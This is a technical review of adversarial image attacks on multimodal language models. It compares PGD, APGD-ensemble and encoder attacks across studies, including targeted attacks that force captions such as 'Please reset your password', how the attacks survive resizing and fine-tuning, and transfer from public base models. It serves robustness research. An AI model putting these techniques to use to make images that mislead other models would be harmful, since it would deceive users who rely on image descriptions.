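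They also show that LLaVA's original projector, a single matrix W, can't filter out the perturbation. If the patch tokens move by a distance Δ, the projected vectors move by at least σΔ, where σ is the smallest singular value of W, the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector. With σ = 0.5, moving the patch tokens by 10 moves the language model's input by at least 5. The proof requires σ to be above zero and doesn't cover the two-layer projector of LLaVA-1.5. It also doesn't guarantee a different answer, since a language model could in principle be insensitive to the change. In practice, Mei and colleagues report that attacks with 100 PGD steps and budgets of no more than 4/255 reduced performance by 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on visual questions.

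### The same image under different prompts

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, found that an attack on the image encoder can damage a model's captions much more than its answers to questions. They tested LLaVA-1.5 and two models that connect the encoder to the language model differently, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP. The attack lowered the match between the encoder's image vector and a text label or caption for the image. They counted a model's caption as a success if using it to search all the reference captions returned one of the right ones for the image. After 20 PGD steps at a budget of 8/255, LLaVA's success rate fell from 36.6% to 13.1% and InstructBLIP's from 37.8% to 1.9%. LLaVA's accuracy fell less on question answering, from 78.4% to 64.4% on VQAv2 (questions about photographs) and from 71.6% to 68.8%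 on ScienceQA (school science questions).

Cui and colleagues give two explanations. A question may concern a part of the image that the attack didn't target. In one example, the attack was aimed at the label "sheep", and LLaVA misdescribed the picture but still answered questions about other things in it. Across VQAv2, questions beginning with "what" lost the most accuracy, and questions beginning with "is", "has" or "can" lost much less. Chance may account for part of that difference, because a model that has lost all information about the image can still guess "yes" or "no" correctly about half the time.

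Cui and colleagues' second explanation is that the prompt may contain enough information to answer without the image. When they added a one-sentence description of the correct object to the prompt, LLaVA's accuracy at naming the main object under the same PGD attack rose from 48.3% to 73.6%. With such a description, BLIP2 scored 97.7% on clean images and 98.4% under a far larger APGD attack, with a budget of 0.2 (51/255). They suspect that BLIP2's answers came from the text and not from the ruined image. Adding a description helps only when someone already knows what the image shows.

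Much of the resistance on VQAv2 came from the choice of attack. Cui and colleagues attacked the encoder's summary of the image without using the question. When Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 through the sequence loss, using the question and its correct answers, VQAv2 accuracy fell to zero at the same budget of 8/255. The two studies used language models of different sizes, but that is unlikely to explain a 64-point gap.

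Optimising an image for one question is a problem for an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask. Mei and colleagues used APGD at 4/255 to make images that attacked captioning, then tested them on question answering, and also tried the reverse. In both cases, the images did little damage to the other task. The encoder attack needs only one image for both tasks. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) examined whether a single image could mislead a model whatever the prompt, and called this property cross-prompt transferability.

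A prompt can also contain other images, which gives the attacker more pixels to change. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) tested OpenFlamingo, an open model that accepts example images with captions before the image it is asked to caption. They tried to force the caption "Please reset your password" at a budget of 1/255. With four examples in the prompt, they succeeded 53.2% of the time when they altered only the last image and 86.0% of the time when they altered all five.

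### Many correct answers

COCO, the usual captioning test set, has several acceptable captions per image. An attack that lowers the probability of "two brown dogs" may push the model towards "a pair of dogs" instead, which raises the loss without causing an error.

The choice of reference answer therefore affects the result. Schlarmann and Hein picked one reference caption for each image. The choice mattered more on VizWiz, a set of visual questions with ten human answers each, because one of the ten was often "unanswerable" while others were accurate. An attack that makes "unanswerable" less likely could push the model towards a correct answer, so they used "unanswerable" as the reference only when more than half of the ten answers were "unanswerable".

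The APGD ensemble deals with this by attacking several reference answers. Malik and colleagues first run APGD at half precision, a 16-bit number format that saves memory, to make different reference answers unlikely. They then set aside the images on which the model's score has fallen below a threshold and attack the rest again at single precision, a more exact 32-bit format that takes more compute.

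### Resizing, tiling and rounding

Researchers often compute a perturbation at the size the encoder expects. A deployed system may receive an image of another size and resize it first, which mixes neighbouring pixels. Suppose the software halves the width and height of an image by averaging each block of four pixels. Changes of +4, −4, −4 and +4 levels within a block cancel out, while a change of +4 in all four pixels survives in full. Because resizing is a weighted average, an attacker who knows the method can include it in the gradient calculation and find changes that survive it.

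Some models cut a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately, along with a reduced copy of the whole image. Each pixel then affects the answer through both its own tile and the reduced copy, so the attacker has to combine the gradients from both. Tiling also lets the model process more pixels, which gives the attacker more values to change. Fox and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who found that neither higher input resolution nor a larger language model made multimodal models more robust to PGD.

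Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file also limits the attack, because the software rounds each pixel value to a whole number. PGD can change a value by a fraction of a level, but a change of 0.4 levels disappears in rounding. At a budget of 1/255, each saved value can only be the original, one level higher or one level lower. An evaluation that passes unrounded images to the model can therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve with a file.

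### The cost of each step

Every step of an attack on the sequence loss requires a forward and backward pass through a language model with billions of parameters. Zini and colleagues measured the computing resources saved by leaving the language model out. The saving grows with the size of the language model. The encoder holds 18% of the parameters in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL they tested, but only 0.9% in the 72-billion-parameter version, which uses the same encoder.

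The encoder attack used 13–16% of the memory on an 80 GB GPU, and an attack on the full model used 44–47%. With Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while the full attack had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes. At those speeds, testing 1,000 images would take about 28 hours with the encoder attack and at least 13 days with the full attack. Mei and colleagues report an eightfold time saving over an APGD ensemble.

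Limited compute also lowers the quality of evaluations. Schlarmann and Hein stopped at 500 APGD steps in their main tests because they didn't have the compute for more, although they saw that additional steps made the attack stronger. Fox and colleagues used half precision and between 5 and 30 steps. Many studies test only a few hundred images, whereas work on classifiers commonly uses all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

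### How undefended models perform

In the first results for this kind of model, from 2023, Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, which combines a CLIP encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 500 steps of APGD on the sequence loss. Without example images in the prompt, the model's CIDEr score on COCO fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at a budget of 1/255, the smallest change to a pixel value that an 8-bit image can store. At 4/255 it fell to 1.7. For comparison, real COCO captions shuffled among the images scored 3.0 on average, so at the larger budget the model's captions matched the images less well than captions taken from random other images.

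At 1/255, many of the wrong captions were fluent and specific. For example, the model described horses grazing in a field as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. At 4/255, some captions were incoherent, and for a picture of giraffes in a zoo the model just repeated "spider web". Someone who relies on the captions would notice the incoherent ones but could easily miss a fluent caption that is wrong.

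Later models with the same type of encoder did no better. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 in the usual way, with standard CLIP as the encoder and LoRA in the language model, and tested it on 500 images from each of six datasets. The first two rows of the table give CIDEr scores for captions, and the other rows give percentage accuracy on visual questions.

| Dataset | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | APGD ensemble, 8/255 |
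|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| Flickr30k | 79.37 | 6.29 | 3.77 | 0.54 |
| VQAv2 | 75.46 | 28.40 | 26.34 | 0 |
| OK-VQA | 56.32 | 11.72 | 8.12 | 0 |
| VizWiz | 43.55 | 9.83 | 8.94 | 0 |
| TextVQA | 42.86 | 6.20 | 6.52 | 0 |

Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 made little difference to accuracy on the visual questions, and accuracy on TextVQA rose slightly. True worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the rise comes from the attack's imperfect search. Replacing the single APGD run with the ensemble made a much larger difference, reducing VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255 from 26.34% to zero. The single run used one reference answer and 100 steps at half precision, and it missed successful perturbations for about a quarter of the questions.

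Zero is also well below what a model could achieve by guessing. VQAv2 contains many yes-or-no questions, and a model given a blank image would answer some of them correctly. The attack therefore steers the model toward wrong answers as well as removing information.

All these models use CLIP, but newer encoders are not automatically safer. Zini and colleagues attacked four newer open models through their encoders, running 50-step attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the targeted attacks, they paired each photograph with another chosen at random. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four runs, for budgets of 0.05 and 0.20 (about 13/255 and 51/255).

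| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.20 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 97.5 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 26.4 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 97.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The paper reports no control with random noise of the same size, which would show how often the language model that compares the descriptions finds a difference without an attack. Judging errors probably can't explain success rates of 93% to almost 100%. The budget of 0.05 is more than three times the 4/255 that Malik and colleagues used, so the two sets of results don't show whether these four models are more or less robust than LLaVA.

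The targeted results are harder to interpret. Zini and colleagues suggest that Phi-3.5-Vision may be an architecture worth studying for its robustness, but the low targeted success rate is weak evidence of that. Quadrupling the budget didn't raise the rate at all, which suggests that the search used the larger budget poorly. The paper also describes the attack inconsistently, since the text names an iterative version of FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign, while the printed algorithm multiplies the step size by the gradient itself. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, small gradients would have produced small steps, and 50 of them might not have used the whole budget.

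### LLaVA compared with Llama 3.2 Vision

In December 2025, Fox and colleagues reported results that appear to contradict those above. They used PGD to attack LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 VQAv2 questions. Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger encoder than LLaVA, and its language model receives image features through added cross-attention layers instead of as tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

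| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

Llama 3.2 Vision's largest loss was 10.4 points, at a budget of 4/255, while LLaVA lost 36.0 points at the largest budget. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama is more robust than LLaVA in this setup, and they tentatively credit its cross-attention design and much larger training set.

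The numbers don't support that conclusion well. Llama's clean accuracy of 42.8% is far below the 75.2% that Meta reports for the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues suspect that they didn't format the prompts or prepare the images as the model requires. A model that gets most questions wrong has fewer points to lose. As a share of clean accuracy, Llama lost 23% at 8/255 and LLaVA only 10%. LLaVA's relative loss is larger only at the two largest budgets, where the changes are plainly visible. Llama also scored higher at 128/255 than at 8/255, which again reflects the search and a sampling error that Fox and colleagues put at 3 to 4 points.

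The attack by Fox and colleagues was also weak. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Malik and colleagues reduced a smaller LLaVA-1.5 to 28.4% at 4/255 with 100 steps of APGD, whereas Fox and colleagues used 5 steps at their smallest budget and 30 at their largest. Their formula for the loss includes the image and the question but no reference answer, so it is unclear which text the attack made less likely. Their scoring was lenient because it accepted any answer that contained one of the human answers or was contained in one, so "no" counts as correct when the human answer is "snow". The study confirms that both models lose accuracy under PGD, but it can't show which is more robust.

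### Why breaking a description is easier than dictating one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong description, and an image has far more wrong descriptions than right ones. The model also generates each token from the ones before it, so changing one important token often makes the rest of the answer wrong too. A targeted attack, by contrast, must make each token of the chosen text the most probable one in its position.

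Schlarmann and Hein measured the difference in effort. They attacked OpenFlamingo on 100 COCO images at 1/255 and varied the number of APGD steps:

| APGD steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

Ten attack steps cut the caption score by about half, but no targeted attack had succeeded by then. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 5,000 lowered the caption score by 12 points and raised the targeted success rate by 71 percentage points. An evaluator who stopped at 10 or 100 steps would have concluded that attackers could rarely control the model's output.

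Longer target sentences are harder to produce. With 500 steps at 1/255 and no example images, Schlarmann and Hein produced the four words "Please reset your password" on 51.7% of images, but an eight-word sentence about side effects after vaccination on only 4.0%. Two independent four-word targets, each with a 51.7% chance, would both succeed about 27% of the time, so the sentence's content may matter as well as its length. A caption model is unlikely to begin describing a photograph of horses with a claim about vaccines. The larger budget of 4/255 removed most of the difference, with success rates of 100% and 83.8%.

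The encoder attack has a similar asymmetry. An attacker can disrupt a description by moving the encoder's vectors away from their original values in almost any direction. To produce a chosen description, Zini and colleagues moved the vectors towards those of one photograph, which could mean giving an image of a dog in a meadow vectors close to those of a lamp in a bedroom. Their loss is also stricter than the goal requires, since many different sets of vectors would lead a model to describe an ambulance, but the loss favours those that match one ambulance picture, including its background and the ambulance's position in the frame. The sequence loss, by contrast, is low for any vectors that produce the chosen words.

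That may be one reason why Malik and colleagues had much more success with targeted attacks. They attacked LLaVA through the sequence loss with 10,000 steps of APGD, using three target captions for each of 25 images. Success rates approached 100% at both 4/255 and 8/255, while Zini and colleagues reached 2% to 41% with 50 steps and a larger perturbation budget. The studies also differ in models, targets and scoring, and 75 attacks is a small sample. But Malik and colleagues used 200 times as many steps, and extra steps made targeted attacks on OpenFlamingo much more successful.

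A targeted attack on an undefended model therefore mainly requires computing time. The attacker can do the computation in advance on their own hardware, and needs to do it only once per image. Schlarmann and Hein chose such small budgets with this case in mind, where a third party publishes an altered picture and an honest user later asks a model to describe it.

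## Does ordinary fine-tuning make a multimodal model easier or harder to attack?

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train a model to give the same answer when an image changes slightly, so any effect on robustness is a by-product. A model with a standard CLIP encoder has little robustness to begin with, so fine-tuning could add some but couldn't remove much. If the encoder is robust, fine-tuning could remove robustness that its developers gained by using more computation and accepting lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

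Experiments so far have found no sign that ordinary fine-tuning makes a fragile model robust, and several suggest that it makes models easier to attack. Whether an already robust classifier stays robust depends mainly on how many layers the developer retrains. Most of this evidence comes from models that output a class or an image region, and little comes from models that answer in text.

### CLIP after fine-tuning with LoRA

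CLIP can classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class, and choosing the closest. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP to do this on eight classification tasks, as the baseline for a defence that trains on adversarial examples. They used ViT-B/16, a smaller image encoder than LLaVA's, and added rank-2 LoRA matrices to all the weight matrices of both the image and text encoders. They trained on 1, 4 or 16 labelled images per class, with more steps when there were more images.

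They attacked the resulting models with FGSM at a budget of 10 and with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 2. These budgets are presumably in pixel levels, which would make them 10/255 and 2/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the datasets and the average over all eight.

| Dataset | Images per class | Clean | FGSM, 10/255 | PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 70.24 | 15.14 | 4.73 |
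| ImageNet | 4 | 71.52 | 14.59 | 5.12 |
| ImageNet | 16 | 73.41 | 14.56 | 5.51 |
| Flowers102 | 1 | 82.45 | 6.70 | 3.15 |
| Flowers102 | 16 | 98.19 | 17.39 | 13.09 |
| OxfordPets | 1 | 92.14 | 23.52 | 17.21 |
| OxfordPets | 16 | 92.18 | 16.28 | 7.14 |
| Average of eight | 1 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 8.3 |
| Average of eight | 16 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 10.0 |

On ImageNet, fine-tuning on 16 images per class instead of 1 raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points but accuracy under PGD by only 0.8. On the other datasets, accuracy under PGD rose in some cases and fell in others. It rose by 10 points on flowers, where clean accuracy also rose substantially, and fell by 10 points on pets, where clean accuracy stayed the same. On average, PGD still made the model misclassify almost nine in ten of the images it had classified correctly without the attack.

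The comparison starts at one image per class and includes no figure for CLIP under attack before fine-tuning. So it shows that CLIP remains fragile when fine-tuned on more data, but not whether fine-tuning made it more or less fragile.

The same rows show that FGSM can badly overstate a model's robustness. With 16 images per class on ImageNet, accuracy was 14.56% under FGSM but 5.51% under PGD, which used a fifth of the perturbation budget. Worst-case accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so FGSM overstated it by at least 9 points. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of common objects, the overstatement was at least 30 points.

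### Segmentation models with adapters

PGD can also be the weaker attack if its search goes wrong. Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, fine-tuned CLIPSeg, which uses CLIP's encoders to produce a mask of the image region that a text prompt describes. They kept the original encoder weights unchanged and trained adapters, small networks inserted between the layers of both encoders.

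The scores below are Dice scores, calculated as twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of the two areas. They are given as percentages, so a perfect mask scores 100. Kvasir-SEG contains endoscopy images, ISIC-16 contains photographs of skin lesions, and CAMUS contains heart ultrasound scans. The budgets correspond to about 3, 8, 26 and 128 levels out of 255, and PGD ran for 40 steps.

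| Dataset | Clean | Attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-SEG | 88.83 | FGSM | 75.08 | 67.57 | 58.36 | 51.81 |
| Kvasir-SEG | 88.83 | PGD | 71.30 | 79.17 | 47.78 | 37.69 |
| ISIC-16 | 92.27 | FGSM | 84.38 | 80.23 | 75.84 | 74.05 |
| ISIC-16 | 92.27 | PGD | 89.34 | 90.36 | 83.24 | 82.65 |
| CAMUS | 89.87 | FGSM | 75.99 | 73.25 | 71.05 | 48.17 |
| CAMUS | 89.87 | PGD | 46.56 | 34.21 | 15.16 | 14.47 |

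The fine-tuned models are clearly vulnerable, since one FGSM step at the smallest budget lowered their scores by 8 to 14 points, but how vulnerable they are is less certain. On the skin photographs, PGD did less damage than FGSM at every budget, and on the endoscopy images it did less damage at 0.03 than at 0.01. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can erase the lesion by turning every pixel the same mid-grey, yet PGD left a score of 82.65. PGD evidently failed to find the strongest attacks, perhaps because of its step size, which the paper doesn't state.

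Budathoki and Dhakal infer that greyscale scans are more vulnerable than colour images, reasoning that an attack on one colour channel leaves the other two intact. But FGSM and PGD change all three channels, and a poor search for adversarial perturbations on the colour datasets would also explain the pattern. The study also has no results for CLIPSeg under attack before fine-tuning, so, like the CLIP experiment, it measures how fragile fine-tuned models are but not how much fine-tuning contributed.

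### A medical model before and after fine-tuning

Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) do report both in *SafeMed-R1*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, which answers in text, on OmniMedVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of medical image, including CT scans, X-rays and microscope slides. They trained on 71,333 image-question pairs and kept 17,662 for testing. They trained one version to answer directly and another to write out its reasoning first. The second version was further trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded the quality of its reasoning. Both versions used LoRA, with rank 64 in the supervised stage and 128 in the reinforcement stage. They don't report whether the vision encoder also received LoRA matrices.

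| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, not fine-tuned | 78.00% | 59.50% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned, direct answers | 95.43% | 26.07% | 27% |
| Fine-tuned, reasoning first | 94.25% | 25.14% | 27% |
| MedGemma-4B, a medical model, not fine-tuned on this data | 68.75% | 54.38% | 79% |

Pramana and colleagues don't report what guessing would score. If every question had four options, it would score 25%, and the fine-tuned models would do no better. With fewer options, they would do worse than guessing. Two other versions, which they fine-tuned on adversarial examples, kept 82.27% and 84.45% under PGD.

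Taken at face value, the results mean that fine-tuning made the model far easier to attack. The fine-tuned versions' higher accuracy on clean inputs doesn't explain this, because under attack they also gave fewer correct answers than the original model. One plausible reason is that they had learned to rely more on the image. Perturbing the image does less damage to the accuracy of a model that gets many of its answers from the wording of the question and the options.

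But the untuned model's 59.5% looks too high for an undefended model. Malik and colleagues reduced an undefended LLaVA-1.5's score to zero on several sets of visual questions at 8/255, so the PGD attack on Qwen3-VL was probably weak. It may also have been weaker on the untuned model than on the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in the exact format of the reference answers, so raising the loss on a reference directly affects the model's output. An untuned model might word the same answer differently, and the attack would then be partly suppressing a wording that the model wasn't going to use.

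The paper does not rule out these possibilities. It gives a budget of 0.01 for the training attack, which it describes as perturbing input embeddings rather than pixels, but it gives no budget for the test attack. The untuned models' scores for each kind of image are all whole percentages, which suggests that they answered about 100 questions of each kind instead of the full test set. However, sampling error on 800 questions is under 2 points, far too small to explain a gap of 33 points.

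### How robustness changes during training

Image classifiers offer a better controlled comparison. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) started from a single vision transformer, the kind of network that CLIP's image encoder uses, pretrained on 14 million labelled images. They fine-tuned it with seven methods on several datasets, producing 231 models. They measured accuracy under a 15-step PGD attack at 1/255, every 50 training steps at first and less often later.

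On Caltech-256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps under LoRA, adapters, full fine-tuning and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms (the constants added in each layer). Accuracy under PGD rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The early rise is weak evidence of robustness, because the new classification layer starts with random weights and at first gets almost everything wrong with or without an attack. The later fall is more informative, because the model lost more than half of its accuracy under PGD while keeping its clean accuracy.

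Li and colleagues attribute the fall to non-robust features, which are pixel patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. As training goes on, the model learns more of these patterns. That would explain why the trade-off was steeper for telling apart 200 bird species than for the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10, because fine distinctions make a model depend more on small details. The CLIP results only partly fit this explanation. Pet breeds and flower species both require fine distinctions, but with more training, robust accuracy fell on pets and rose on flowers.

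A short calculation accompanies the experiments. It considers a linear classifier with d weak features, each of which has average η for one class and −η for the other, with random variation of standard deviation 1. Fine-tuning changes k of the weights. For the classifier to reach 99% accuracy, according to the paper, the features must satisfy:

η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

Full fine-tuning sets k = d, which lowers the bound to 2.33/√(2d). The paper concludes that a fully fine-tuned model can rely on features that are individually weaker and therefore easier to reverse. But the derivation wrongly adds the k updated features to the original d as if they were new and independent, though they are the same features with larger weights. In the paper's example, full fine-tuning doubles every weight. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier never changes the sign of its output, so the classifier makes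 the same decisions and an attack needs the same η. The calculation therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be worse than other methods, though the measured decline doesn't depend on it.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and frozen encoders

To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy and robustness at every checkpoint, kept the checkpoints that no other beat on both measures, and computed the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the method offers a better trade-off between the two.

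| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | Low-rank changes to attention layers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Compacter | Small added modules | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| BitFit | Bias terms | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
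| Linear probing | Final layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets, though mostly by small margins. Linear probing, which keeps the whole pretrained network frozen, did worse than full fine-tuning on all five. These comparisons reflect the best checkpoints during training. A developer who trains until clean accuracy stops improving ends up with a model whose robustness has fallen to its lowest point, which on Caltech-256 was about 10% for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

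The poor result for linear probing has a precedent in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021), which compared classifiers fine-tuned from ordinary ImageNet pretraining with classifiers trained without it. The fine-tuned classifiers were usually more accurate on clean images but less robust, and those with part of the network frozen were less robust than those with every layer retrained. Freezing a layer preserves any fragile features it has. Retraining every layer can change those features but doesn't remove them all. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that attacks made on a pretrained encoder still worked after full fine-tuning.

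### Fine-tuning a model that is already robust

Frozen layers can pass on robustness as well as fragility. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on top of a robust network's features inherited its robustness without adversarial training on the new task.

Fine-tuning more than the last few layers can make a model easier to attack. *CARTL* (2021) transferred two adversarially trained classifiers, one from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and the other from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It varied how many of the last layers were retrained and attacked each resulting model with 100 steps of PGD. Retraining the last few layers improved both accuracy and robustness on the new task. As more layers were retrained, accuracy kept rising, but robustness dropped quickly and became negligible.

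*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, describes a similar experiment on another robust network. Retraining only the final layer and the batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, kept robustness about the same or improved it. Retraining more blocks drastically reduced both robustness and clean accuracy. Clean accuracy rose in the *CARTL* experiment, so the gain from deeper retraining may depend on the datasets.

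The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), however, concludes from other studies that adversarially trained networks seem to give more robust models after fine-tuning. Both findings can be true, because a model could lose most of its initial robustness during fine-tuning and still end up more robust than one with an ordinary starting point.

Researchers have tried to preserve robustness during fine-tuning without repeating adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the whole network with methods from lifelong learning, which teach a network a new task while preserving what it learned before, and report that it kept its robustness with high clean accuracy. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) fine-tunes only the layers that contribute little to robustness, using unaltered data. To identify them, the method finds the small change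 to each layer's weights that most increases the loss on adversarial examples, and selects the layers where even this change barely raises the loss.

The closest evidence for multimodal models comes from Malik and colleagues, who replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA with encoders that had gone through large-scale adversarial training. They kept these encoders frozen and trained the projector and language model on ordinary data. The resulting models were far more robust than LLaVA with standard CLIP, even though neither the projector nor the language model was trained on adversarial examples, because the language model learned to use features that were already stable. They also found that updating the encoder lowered robustness, but they tested this during instruction tuning on adversarial examples rather than ordinary data.

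If allowed perturbations can move a frozen encoder's output only a limited distance, fine-tuning the language model doesn't change that limit. But it can make the answer more sensitive to small differences in the encoder's output, for example when the model learns to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. So if the encoder is robust, applying LoRA only to the language model is probably safer than training all the weights together, as Qwen3-VL's developers do, but no one has measured how much safer.

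### The comparison that would settle it

The results so far can't be combined into one estimate of how fine-tuning affects robustness. The CLIP and classifier experiments score a choice among fixed classes, the segmentation study scores areas, and only *SafeMed-R1* scores text. Perturbation budgets run from 1/255 to half the range of pixel values, and at least two of the PGD attacks appear to have been weak. The studies differ even more in their baselines, since some compare a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, some compare it with a classifier trained from scratch, and some have no baseline. Clean accuracy usually changes too, so a model can gain robust accuracy just by learning the task, as CLIP did on flowers.

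A controlled experiment would start with two versions of one multimodal model, one with a standard encoder and one with a robust encoder. Each would be fine-tuned on the same data in separate runs from the same starting weights, with training limited to the projector, LoRA in the language model, or LoRA in both the language model and the encoder, and with all weights trained in a final run. The task should be one the original model already does reasonably well, and the score should count only questions that every version answers correctly on clean images, to remove differences in clean accuracy. Every version, including the original, would face the same strong attack, such as the APGD ensemble, at several budgets, with reference answers in that version's own wording. Testing each model on blank images would show how much it relies on the picture, and testing checkpoints during training would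 reveal any decline like the one in the classifiers.

Li and colleagues ran much of this design on image classifiers with the standard starting point, and left models with defences to future work. Pramana and colleagues compared a model that answers in text before and after fine-tuning, but they used only a standard starting point and did not establish that the attack was equally strong in both cases. No one appears to have published the full comparison for a multimodal model.

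## Do adversarial images made on one model work on another?

An attacker who relies on transfer needs a substitute model to compute gradients on. If the target is a fine-tuned model, the natural choice is the public base model it was fine-tuned from. The two models share many weights, or at least started with the same ones, so they are usually much more alike than two networks trained separately by different teams.

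In this grey-box case, images made on the base model often still work on the fine-tuned version if its vision encoder stayed frozen. If fine-tuning changed the encoder, the results range from almost complete transfer to none. Between unrelated models, transfer depends more on the attacker's goal. Images that make one model misdescribe them also mislead other models fairly often, including commercial ones, but images meant to get past safety training have mostly worked only on the models used to make them.

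### Why a weakness can survive fine-tuning

A frozen encoder is the same in the base model and the private one, so an attack on it produces the same distorted image vectors in both. The final answers can still differ because fine-tuning may have changed the projector and the language model. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* calls this situation quasi-white-box.

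If fine-tuning did change the encoder, a linear model shows why an old perturbation might still work. Take again a scorer with 150,528 weights of size 0.001, whose score an attacker raises by 2.36 with a budget of 4/255. Suppose fine-tuning changes each weight wᵢ by an amount Δᵢ. The old perturbation then raises the new score by:

ε · Σ |wᵢ| + ε · Σ sign(wᵢ) Δᵢ

The first term is the original 2.36. If every Δᵢ has size 0.001, as large as the weight itself, and a random sign, the contributions to the second term mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.006. Fine-tuning would then have set about half of the weights to zero and doubled the rest, but the attack would be about as strong as before. The attack would weaken only if the weight changes systematically opposed the perturbation, and ordinary fine-tuning does not optimize for that.

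A deep network is less predictable, because a change in one layer alters the input to every later layer. Fine-tuning also moves the boundaries between classes. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* plots adversarial images whose encoder outputs had left their original class, but which the classifier labelled correctly after fine-tuning. Images whose outputs lay much further from the original class still fooled it. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that larger perturbations transferred far better than minimal ones between separately trained digit classifiers.

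Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* that a pretrained encoder's weights have almost converged, so fine-tuning mostly changes the new layers that learn the task. This is plausible when the new task resembles the old one, but they don't measure how far the encoder's weights moved.

### Attacks on encoders whose later task is unknown

In a downstream-agnostic attack, the attacker uses a public encoder without knowing what task it will later be used for. The 2023 paper tested an extreme version, in which the attacker computes a single perturbation, here with a budget of 10/255, and adds it to every image. The encoders were small ResNet-18 networks pretrained with fourteen methods, most of which need no labels. The table gives success rates in per cent for the encoders pretrained on ImageNet, averaged over the fourteen methods. The columns differ in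 the images that the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

| Task of the finished classifier | Attacker used CIFAR-10 images | Attacker used ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 84.8 |
| STL10 (ten classes of object) | 56.7 | 64.3 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet | 73.6 | 78.8 |

The attacker's images didn't have to resemble the task's images. A perturbation computed on small photographs of animals and vehicles succeeded against traffic-sign classifiers 72% of the time. Using images closer to the encoder's training data raised the success rate by 5 to 8 percentage points on all four tasks. A perturbation fitted to each image separately would probably succeed more often, since a universal one has to work on dissimilar images.

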